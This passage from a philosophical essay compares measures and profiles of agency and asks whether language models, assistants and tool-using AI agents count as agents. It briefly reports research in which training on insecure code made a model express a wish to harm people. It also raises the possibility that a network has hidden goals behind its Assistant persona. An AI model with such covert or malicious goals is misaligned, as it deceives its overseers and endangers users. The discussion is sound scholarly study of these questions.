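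In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Nothing the mouse does could show whether it wanted to end up there, so zero is again the right score. Rajcic and Søgaard think the score depends on how one sets up the model. This is true, because the mouse might care about its route or how soon it arrives, and a model that includes those outcomes could give a higher score, though for a different goal.

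They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory deal with the black hole, because it accounts for how little the mouse can do. But the best possible performance is then the same as random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero. The experimenter can at least conclude from this that the test is useless.

Another measure, empowerment, can explain why a score is zero. It is the most information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what it will observe next. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use it to compare simulated agents in a maze. Empowerment is zero for the mouse at the black hole. For a mouse that can reliably go left or right and see where it has ended up, it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the mouse chooses at random. A mouse that chooses at random can affect what it observes, but its behaviour gives no evidence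 that it prefers either outcome.

### Which cheese, and whose?

The objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always add another detail to the goal, and that all these goals may predict the same run through the maze.

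These measures can partly determine which goal a system is pursuing. Two goals that predict the same behaviour in one maze will usually predict different behaviour in another, so an experimenter can distinguish them by offering the mouse a choice between bread and a yellow sponge. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a narrower goal fitted the agent's behaviour better than the goal they had given it. But a measure can only compare goals that researchers have thought of, in situations they have tried. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the goal in the model's instructions, so they learn how well the model pursues that goal but not whether it has others.

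The measures work least well when several agents interact. Suppose two mice can both smell the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice then depends on the other's, so the causal graph contains a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't allow. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One can still measure one mouse's goal-directedness by treating the other as part of the environment, as long as the other doesn't change its behaviour in response. That assumption may be reasonable if the other mouse is mechanical, but it is much less reasonable for AI agents that negotiate with people or with each other.

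Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. This result is a good reason not to expect every system to store a goal in the same place. But it is little evidence against Arghal and colleagues' method, which reads the activity of a single model while it works on a known task.

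### Does it follow that no measure is objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model somebody has chosen for it. They are right that every score depends on a choice of goals, outcomes and environment. But as with frames of reference for agency in general, this does not make the result a matter of opinion. All three measures can be objective in the sense that other people can check the result and find it wrong, though there is probably no measure that gives a system a single degree of goal-directedness for every goal and environment.

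The practical disagreement is smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to put many AI agents into realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first deciding what anyone's goals are. This would deal better with bluffing mice, but researchers would still have to decide which situations to simulate and what to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that people keep changing how they use AI agents, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic.

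## Is agency one scale or several?

Measures of goal-directedness cover only one way agents can differ. A rat and a chess program might pursue their goals equally consistently, but the rat finds its own food and the program plans further ahead. It makes sense to ask which of the two is more of an agent if these differences all lie on a single scale, but there may be no answer if they lie on several.

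### Ladders

The oldest scale is in Aristotle's *On the Soul*, where the principle that makes a thing alive is usually translated as its "soul". Plants have only a nutritive soul, animals can also perceive, and people can also reason. John Sowa's essay *Agents* sets out a finer version with six functions: nutrition, perception, desire, locomotion, imagery and thought. Every creature that perceives also has nutrition, and creatures that reason have all the other functions.

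In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) ranks creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour. Natural selection produces varied designs and keeps the ones that work, but a merely Darwinian creature cannot change the design it was born with. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions and repeat the successful ones. Popperian creatures first test actions on an inner model of the world, which in Karl Popper's phrase "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, improve that model with tools made by others, above all words. Each kind is a subset of the one before.

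Rosslenbroich and colleagues distinguish five levels, and say that the upper three shade into one another.

| Level of agency | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organismic | Keeping itself alive | A cell maintains its membrane |
| Ontogenetic | Growing and maturing | A plant produces leaves, then flowers |
| Directed | Responding to its surroundings in set ways | A bacterium follows a trail of food |
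| Directed, with extended flexibility | Choosing between ways to reach a goal | A lion hunts |
| With a preconceived goal | Pursuing a goal detached from the present situation | A person prepares for next year |

A lion combines many movements to catch prey when it is hungry, but when it has just eaten, it does not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow. Tomasello's four kinds of agent, which range from lizards to humans, overlap with the top two levels.

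Anyone who arranges these kinds as a ladder claims that each presupposes the ones below it. Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* that this can be true even though evolution produces a branching tree, as long as no branch has a higher ability without the lower ones. He adds a rung below Dennett's Skinnerian creatures for animals that learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. A 2013 review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng supports this order. All the animals known to learn by trial and error can also learn such associations, while some others, such as spiders and wasps, have so far been shown to learn only associations of this kind.

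The evidence has gaps because experimenters can miss an ability by using the wrong test. The two kinds of learning are also hard to separate. An animal that repeats an action after getting food may have learned only that the experience of performing the action predicts food.

Machines don't have to follow this order, because engineers can build a higher ability without the lower ones. A chess program with handwritten rules can try out moves internally and discard the bad ones, as a Popperian creature does, without learning from a game. It also plans without feeding, growing or repairing itself, so it doesn't fit Aristotle's ladder or the five levels.

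Even on a scale designed for machines, a system can have a higher ability without the lower ones. In 1986, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed eight levels of competence for mobile robots, each building on the earlier ones. They start with avoiding obstacles and end with planning and anticipating what others will do. A chess program can anticipate its opponent's moves even though it can't avoid obstacles.

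One could defend the ladders by reinterpreting their lower rungs. Sowa suggests in *Agents* that nutrition for a robot is recharging its battery, and for a program it is obtaining computer time and storage. But Sowa calls these metaphors, and a chess program usually relies on people for its computer time and storage. Rosslenbroich and colleagues have a simpler defence. They hold that there is no agency without life, so a chess program isn't on their ladder. This is consistent, but it means we cannot use their levels to describe how a chess program differs from a thermostat.

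### Dimensions

The alternative to a single scale is an agency profile, which describes a system by its position on several dimensions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions, most of which have a minimal form and a more demanding one.

| Dimension | Minimal form | Demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Chooses actions by working out their outcomes and how valuable these are |
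| Autonomy | Starts to act without anyone activating it | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Controls a virtual environment, or a physical one under supervision | Acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching later ones | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acts on beliefs that are its own reasons | Can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

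Chai and Railton list seven capacities in a working paper updated in July 2026. Representation means detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available actions. Goal-directedness means having or acquiring goals and using resources such as energy to pursue them. Expectation means using these two capacities to assign each action an expected value, and decision-making means selecting an action on that basis or another. Planning and self-monitoring concern sequences of actions over time. Learning means noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations. Autonomy is the capacity to do all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on to check for dust has modest capacities overall, but Chai and Railton count it as an agent.

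Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction from the people it works for, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on how much the system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal directly to dividing goals into many subgoals and balancing the goals against one another. At the top level, a system can also generate its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. *Nature* published a version of the scheme in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

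All three schemes cover goals, autonomy and planning, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat planning as part of goal complexity. Chai and Railton have no dimension for efficacy, and they treat learning as a separate capacity, whereas Dung includes it in autonomy. Only Dung makes acting for reasons one of the main dimensions, and only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality.

Different accounts sometimes define the same term differently. A newly hatched turtle that crawls to the sea has nobody directing it, so it would count as fully autonomous on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, but it has only minimal autonomy on Dung's because it relies on instinct.

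Generality is a doubtful dimension of agency, since it seems closer to intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition of an AI agent they examine explicitly includes it. They give ChatGPT-3.5, which could only answer messages, a higher generality score than a self-driving car. The chatbot could deal with more subjects, but that doesn't obviously make it more of an agent.

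Other schemes use different dimensions. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use eight. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses three: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Preference rigidity and goal persistence concern how firmly a system holds to its preferences and goals. Goal complexity doesn't capture this, since an AI agent could pursue a very complicated goal and drop it as soon as somebody asked.

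### Which dimensions can vary independently?

Dung argues that the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness, because they describe how a system pursues its goals. A robot that moves entirely at random can move around and knock things over without help, but it isn't pursuing any goal. Otherwise, any of the four can in principle be high while the others are low. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, can plan and reflect on their reasons as well as anyone, but have almost no efficacy in Dung's sense.

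AI developers can also vary some dimensions separately. As *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Giving a language model a web browser increases its efficacy without changing the model. Other changes affect several dimensions at once. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity.

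Chai and Railton's seven capacities are less separable. Expectation by definition combines representation and goal-directedness, so a system cannot have it without both. Autonomy is independence in exercising the other six capacities. Chai and Railton present their list as a description of how the parts of an agent work together, and it is closer to that than to a set of independent scales.

Planning is easy to overestimate from behaviour alone. Beavers take months to build a dam, but they seem to respond to the sound of running water, without necessarily having a dam in mind. Dennett describes an experiment in which Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dung counts sensitivity to what is useful for later goals as planning only if the animal has learned it, so building a dam by instinct would not count as planning.

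### Five systems compared

The table below rates five systems on Dung's dimensions. The chess program is AlphaZero, and the AI agent is a current language model that uses tools to carry out a task. "Low" means that a system meets only the minimal condition, "high" that it meets the demanding one, and "medium" that it falls in between. An asterisk marks a judgement that goes beyond what Dung says about the system or its kind.

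| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Low | Low | High* | None | None |
| Rat | High* | High | High | Low | Low* |
| Person | High | High | High | High | High |
| Chess program | High* | Low | Low* | Medium* | None* |
| AI agent | At least low* | Medium* | Medium* | High* | Unclear* |

A bacterium reliably seeks food and avoids harm, which is enough for minimal goal-directedness. A rat scores high because it stops working for food it has learned to dislike, at least until long practice turns the work into a habit. AlphaZero scores high because it compares moves by how good the resulting positions are. People do the same with a much wider range of outcomes. An AI agent meets the minimum because it keeps working towards its task when one method fails, but it is harder to tell whether it evaluates possible outcomes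 as the demanding form requires.

The bacterium *E. coli* moves without anyone starting it but doesn't learn new responses, so its autonomy is low. Dung regards mammals as highly autonomous because they act unprompted and develop new preferences during their lives. People are highly autonomous too. Dung cites game-playing systems that learn from rewards as examples of minimal autonomy. AlphaZero taught itself to play well, but somebody has to start each game. AI agents have also learned most of what they know, but Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that a request, a schedule or some other outside event still starts most of them.

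In the efficacy column, a bacterium scores higher than an AI agent that can spend money and send messages around the world. This is because Dung's scale measures whether a system needs anybody's help to affect the physical world, regardless of the size of the effect. A bacterium, a rat and most people need no help. AlphaZero controls only a virtual board, and an AI agent acts mainly through computers, often under supervision. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which considers how much the effects matter to people, the AI agent would probably score far higher than the bacterium.

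Dung expects all mammals to have at least the minimal form of planning, but thinks planning takes more intelligence than a bacterium has. AlphaZero looks many moves ahead, but never beyond the end of the game. Its medium rating is a compromise, because Dung doesn't say whether to measure a plan's length in steps or in time. An AI agent can draw up and revise a plan with many steps on almost any subject, and people can carry out plans that last for years.

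The entries in the intentionality column are the least certain, except the one for people, who are Dung's clearest example of agents acting for reasons. Bacteria lack the intelligence intentionality requires. Rats may well have beliefs, but there is little reason to think they reflect on them. AlphaZero evaluates moves without considering whether its reasons for them are good. An AI agent can give reasons for what it does and revise them when somebody objects, but it is disputed whether these reasons actually produce its behaviour.

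### Ranking profiles

Dung proposes that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule doesn't require weighting the dimensions. It ranks the person in the table above all four other systems, and the rat above the bacterium. The three living things can therefore be ranked in order, but the machines don't fit into that order. The rat has more autonomy and efficacy than either machine but plans less well than both. Even the bacterium can't be ranked below the chess program, because it scores higher on efficacy.

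Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of four AI systems illustrate the effect of insisting on a complete ranking. The systems, all now several years old, include Waymo's self-driving car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that they rated with access to tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
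| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung's rule settles three of the six possible comparisons. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. To compare the car with Claude, one has to give the dimensions weights. If these are *w*_A for autonomy, *w*_E for efficacy, *w*_C for goal complexity and *w*_G for generality, then

score(car) − score(Claude) = (4 − 3)*w*_A + (4 − 3)*w*_E + (4 − 4)*w*_C + (2 − 3)*w*_G = *w*_A + *w*_E − *w*_G.

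The car therefore scores higher unless generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. With equal weights, it leads 14 to 13.

Even equal weights are not neutral, because the levels only rank systems. We have no reason to think the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 3 to 4. If the levels of generality were numbered 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, the order would be the same, but Claude would win 16 points to 14.

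Some dimensions already involve weighting, because they combine more than one factor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give complete control over a simulated environment the same efficacy score, 3, as a minor influence on the physical world. They say these weightings may need adjusting for different uses. Dung's autonomy dimension similarly combines acting unprompted with learning from experience, and an AI agent may be much better at learning.

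Dung's rule doesn't require weighting the dimensions, but its rankings still depend on which dimensions one includes. Claude ranks above AlphaGo on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions. If one added goal persistence, from *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, AlphaGo might well score higher on it, because no one can persuade AlphaGo to stop trying to win at Go. Neither system would then rank above the other.

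A particular purpose can still justify particular weights, so not every ranking is arbitrary. A regulator who wants to prevent accidents has a good reason to care more about efficacy than generality. Dung suggests that autonomy, efficacy and planning matter most for whether an AI system could accumulate power against people's wishes, while the ability to reflect on one's interests might matter more for whether a system deserves moral concern. A self-driving car could rank above a language model for one purpose and below it for another. Without a purpose, there is probably no fact about which has more agency overall.

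### Is there a minimum?

Agency comes in degrees, but it can still have a minimum. Similarly, people are either in debt or not, and those in debt can owe more or less. Dung requires at least minimal goal-directedness, which excludes tables and pocket calculators. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also require a goal, and add that an agent must be able to influence its environment.

Ferreira sets a higher minimum, requiring an agent to perceive its situation, have commitments, weigh what matters, observe limits on what it may do, and revise all of these in light of what happens. A system that completely lacks any of the five is not an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira developed this account with AI assistants in mind, and it is less clear how to apply it to organisms. A bacterium senses its surroundings and adjusts to them, but it is hard to say what would count as a bacterium observing a limit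 on what it may do.

There is good reason to require at least Dung's minimum. Without some requirement about goals, a rock that blocks a stream and floods a valley might score high for efficacy. Those effects would count towards the rock's agency only if it were pursuing a goal.

The line is much less clear for thermostats. A thermostat seems goal-directed because it keeps a room near a certain temperature despite open windows and cold nights. But Dung relies on Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict what it does, and for a thermostat it helps very little. Chai and Railton allow that a similarly simple system, a light switch that responds to movement, might have the most basic dimension of agency, but say that people don't think of it as having much agency.

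A low minimum also does little to distinguish AI systems from one another, so Longin proposes levels between minimal agency and the kind that requires intentions. One candidate is a minimal theory of mind, which involves tracking others' goals and where they last came across an object, without representing their beliefs. This would separate some robots from diagnostic software. But Longin arranges the levels on a single scale, which creates the same difficulty as the older ladders. A program could plan very well without tracking anyone else, and it is unclear why it should then rank below a robot that can follow a person's gaze but cannot plan.

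Where exactly the minimum for agency lies matters most when something else depends on it, such as whether a law about agents applies. Lawmakers might then have to choose a precise line, even if systems just above and just below it hardly differ. The choice makes little difference to a description of a thermostat, which cannot learn, plan or reflect whether or not it counts as an agent.

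## Are language models, and the systems built on them, agents?

People who disagree about whether a language model is an agent may have different things in mind: the neural network that predicts text, the assistant that developers make by training that network further, or the AI agent, in which a program runs the assistant in a loop. An argument that one of these is not an agent may not apply to the others.

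### From predicting text to carrying out a task

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A simple routine outside the network draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

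P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | prompt) = P(*w*₁ | prompt) × P(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | prompt, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

In an example from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, "A cat is" might continue with "an animal" 90% of the time and with "cute" 10% of the time. The network learns these probabilities during pre-training, when it predicts the next token of a real text and an algorithm then adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable.

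*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They first format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the network continues it with the assistant's next reply. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The network is still only predicting text, but a helpful answer is now the most likely continuation. Developers then train the network further on such dialogues, in a stage called post-training, to make the replies they prefer more probable, though the assistant still produces them one token at a time.

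An AI agent consists of a network and an ordinary program around it. At each step, the program puts together a text containing the task, a description of the available tools, notes from memory and the result of the previous step. The network continues this text, often with reasoning followed by a command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and repeats this until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

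Coscientist, a 2023 chemistry system that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss, worked this way. When a user asked for a Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining carbon atoms, the network produced the word "GOOGLE" followed by search terms, and the program ran the search. The network also wrote code to calculate the quantities and looked up how to operate a heater-shaker, which the system then used in a real laboratory.

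| | What it consists of | What it produces | What it keeps between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A network | Probabilities for the next token | Nothing except the text so far |
| Assistant | The same network after post-training | A reply | The conversation |
| AI agent | The assistant's network and a program with tools and memory | Commands and their effects | The conversation, notes and files |

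Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts AI agents with older software that runs unattended. A Kubernetes operator, for example, keeps a group of servers in a specified state by applying corrections written by a developer. An AI agent can take a goal stated in plain English and work out a course of action that nobody wrote in advance. Today's systems can do this for days at a time, continuing from their notes when the full record of their work is too long for the network to process at once.

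### Which of the three would be the agent?

The network by itself is a poor candidate for an agent. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and might be negotiating for the buyer of a car in one and for its seller in another. If the network were one agent with one set of goals, it would have to want the price both low and high. It makes more sense to say there are either two agents here or none.

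In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a genuine mind. This account explains the car sale well, since each conversation has its own quasi-agent. It is harder to apply to an AI agent whose notes outlast any one conversation. If a company replaced the network with a newer one halfway through a task but kept the notes, it is unclear whether the same agent would finish the task.

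*Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) takes such instability as a reason to doubt that these systems are agents at all, and recommends measuring their continuity and consistency before, during and after deployment. Such measurement is a good idea, but an agent only has to stay stable for as long as its action takes. A system that pursues one aim through three days of work has been stable enough for that work, even if a slightly different prompt would have produced a different character.

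### Playing a character

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling stone and a person running for a bus, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, a language model can continue a text about almost any character, and some of these characters may be agents even if the model is not. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why a text predictor would come to simulate characters. What people write depends on what they believe, want and intend, so a model can predict their words better if it infers these from the text so far.

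*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) develops the comparison using the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer just as consistently without having settled on an object. If the questioner gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. The paper therefore describes a model as playing a distribution of characters at once. But an AI agent can settle on one object by writing it in a file before the first question and consulting the file from then on.

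In February 2026, Marks and colleagues applied the idea to assistants in their persona selection model. They propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the network learned to simulate. This helps explain, for example, why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become malicious in this way.

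Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the networks that occur when a network reads text in which people are sarcastic or secretive. Strengthening one of these patterns makes the Assistant behave that way too. This is good evidence that the network represents the Assistant partly in the same way it represents other characters, but it does not show whether the Assistant acts.

Role play is a weak reason to deny that an AI agent acts, because someone playing a role can really do what the character does. An actor who plays a chess champion and works out the moves during filming is really playing chess, even though an actor who plays a murderer doesn't kill anyone. Similarly, if the network predicts that the Assistant would delete a file, and the program carries out the command, the file is actually deleted.

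If a language model is playing a character, the Assistant, it is unclear whether the network or the character is acting. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. The network may have its own goals and play the Assistant only as a means to them, or it may be more like an operating system, running the Assistant without having goals of its own. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* adds that longer post-training might make future systems less like characters.

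Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini propose that something lacks mental states of its own if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. Sorbonne Université's course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* call this the Reality Requirement. It excludes a marionette, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain each movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language-model systems pass, since no designer has beliefs about each particular output. But if there were an alien behind the mask, the Assistant would fail as the marionette does, and the alien would be the agent.

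### Goals from outside

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that AI systems are complex tools that carry out purposes set by people. Their developers choose the goals, correct unwanted behaviour, and deliberately build in any randomness. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) similarly argues that drawing one output at random from several is not a choice.

Keshet is right about that, but it does not settle whether these systems are agents. A developer can switch off the randomness, so that the program always takes the most probable token. An AI agent would still choose between commands based on its instructions and observations, so if it acts at all, the random draw is not what makes it an agent. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which in this account requires a system to own its commitments and attribute its actions to itself. A language model could fail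 to meet these conditions and still act.

Rehak also holds that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which Arghal and colleagues used a probe to recover a rough map of a grid from a language model's internal activity. The claim that the goals come from outside is much better supported, since users and developers do set the tasks. But, like Popa's similar objection, it matters more for responsibility than for whether the system acts.

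Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make a more careful version of the argument. They accept that every agent starts with goals it did not choose, but require it to develop new ones from its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food may learn from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then start trying to crack open any object it comes across, a goal it did not start with. In their view, Coscientist was still closer to a tool than to an agent. It had only four tools and could not add more, and the program erased its memory after each experiment.

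They expected these obstacles to be overcome, and suggested combining Coscientist's tools with a lasting memory and the ability to write new tools. Many AI agents of 2026 have both. They can save what they learn in one task for use in the next, and write a program when no existing tool will do. They also form subgoals, such as repairing a test before using it to find a fault. Most of these subgoals serve the task and end with it, so they don't show that the system has developed anything like the monkey's new interest in cracking things. Better evidence of such a change would be an AI agent that learns during one project that its notes are unreliable, and makes a point of checking them in later projects without being told to. Under van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conditions, such a system would have a strong claim to be an agent.

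### Nothing at stake

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions for minimal agency to language models and concludes that ChatGPT is a language automaton, not an autonomous agent. It does not produce or maintain itself through its own activity, and it has no norms of its own. Longer tasks and better memory do much less to answer this objection, because an AI agent that works for a week still loses nothing if the work goes badly.

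This objection is decisive only if an agent's norms must come from keeping itself going, which is the weakest step in the argument against machine agency. Barandiaran and Almendros still distinguish language models from ordinary tools. They describe a "midtended" form of agency, in which a person and a model form an intention together. For example, somebody who accepts a model's suggested ending to a half-written sentence may adopt a thought that a pen or typewriter would not have supplied.

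### Learning what an action leads to

On Butlin's account, an agent must have learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. A language model trained only to predict text does not meet this condition. If it wrongly predicts the next word of a novel during training, the novel still continues as written, so the model cannot learn to produce one word in order to influence what comes next. When the model later generates a long text, each output does become part of its input, but by then its training is over.

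If developers use reinforcement learning to reward complete replies, an early word can become more probable because of the good ending it leads to. According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin argued in 2024 that this makes chatbots such as ChatGPT agents, but added that their training rewarded individual replies and not whole conversations. Such a chatbot could learn to set up the end of a reply, but would have less opportunity to learn to ask a question whose answer would help it several replies later.

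Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that take many commands. Suppose a model has to repair a program. Running the tests doesn't fix the program, but the results show where the fault is and so make a later reward more likely. A model that learns to run the tests for this reason resembles DQN, which learned to make moves that scored nothing immediately but led to points later. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada goes further and calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems.

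Butlin holds that a model remains an agent after its training ends, because that training still explains why it produces its outputs. A developer might then train a second model only to imitate records of the first one's work, which is a common way to make a cheaper model. The second model might run the same tests and make the same repairs, but, oddly, it would not be an agent on Butlin's 2022 account, because its own training was not sensitive to the effects of its outputs.

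Memory may reduce this difficulty. The slides describe Butlin's later view that a system can also learn while in use. Butlin's clearest example is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses what it learns in later ones. If the imitating model runs in such a loop, it can learn from its own failures that testing first works better. The whole system would then be an agent by Butlin's standard, even though its network had only learned to imitate.

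### Is a stored goal a desire?

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this idea to Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each of the 25 characters, with a separate memory file for each. One character, Isabella, had instructions to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited nine others, and three of them invited more. The stored goal combined with stored information about the other characters to produce the invitations, much as a desire combines with beliefs to produce an action.

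Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading theories, this is enough for the characters to have beliefs and desires. The sentences in memory represent things and cause behaviour, as Fodor required, and attributing beliefs and desires to the characters makes their behaviour predictable, as Dennett required. An experimenter can test the causal claim more directly than in a rat, by editing the goal or a piece of information and seeing whether the invitations change. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report that the characters became less believable when Park and colleagues removed their ability to plan or to reflect on their memories. These abilities therefore affected behaviour, although how believable the characters seem to people does not measure their agency.

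Butlin agrees that Smallville's characters are agents, but denies that a stored goal is always a desire. The slides illustrate this with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he can but sees nothing good about doing so. Butlin thinks that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and that a creature must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. Smallville's characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and the characters reflected on their memories but not on those goals. AI agents that drop a subgoal when it conflicts with another come closer to meeting it, but they usually don't revise their main task.

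This dispute matters more for whether an AI system has wellbeing than for whether it acts. Davidson counted even a yen to drink paint as a pro attitude, so by his standard Radioman, who is simply disposed to turn on radios, acts when he turns one on.

A sceptic can still doubt that the network means anything by the sentences it stores. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by Grindrod that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them by using a correspondence between its internal states and the world. The overview replies that this would not show that the model refers to anything intentionally, and finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in AI systems. The reply is fair, since a road sign can point to a town without intending to. But unlike a road sign, an AI agent can correct its notes and then act differently because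 of the correction.

Some functional definitions of agency avoid the terms "belief" and "desire". According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, also require an agent to use such a model to reliably choose the best action. An AI system that predicts the results of three possible repairs and picks the most promising one appears to meet this definition, if the predictions determine its choice.

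### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi calls language models agents, though he accepts that they understand nothing. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that they process the form of a text statistically to do what people do by understanding its meaning. He concludes that we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. In a later talk, summarised in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether they really think.

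Van Lier argues in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that ChatGPT does not produce meaningful texts on its own, because a user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it. On this view, the agent that produces the text is a collaboration between a person and a machine, in which the person supervises and supplies the intelligence. Timaite and Castelle also reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system in *Agents without Agency*.

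Van Lier's description fitted the chatbots of 2023 well. It fits less well when someone gives an AI agent one instruction and looks at the result two days later, because that person took no part in the work itself. Floridi's phrase "without intelligence" is also harder to defend now, at least on Poole and Mackworth's definition of intelligence, since AI agents adapt to circumstances and learn from experience, whether or not they understand anything in the way people do.

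Van Lier's second objection is to Floridi's concept of an agent. In 2004, Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent as a system within an environment that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power over the environment. They accepted that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "agent" then means no more than "cause". No improvement in AI could answer this objection, because the definition includes even the first chatbot. Wong (2025) similarly complains that Floridi and many others assume artificial systems can act, but do not ask how this is possible.

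Van Lier prefers Steward's idea that an agent is something that can have things up to it, and asks whether a language model can decide not to respond, or settle anything without a prompt. The model by itself cannot, because it calculates probabilities for whatever text it receives. An AI agent built on the model can wait for a result, schedule a check for the next morning, or conclude that nothing needs doing. Its instructions limit these options, but Steward requires only that an agent have some options.

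### When many copies work together

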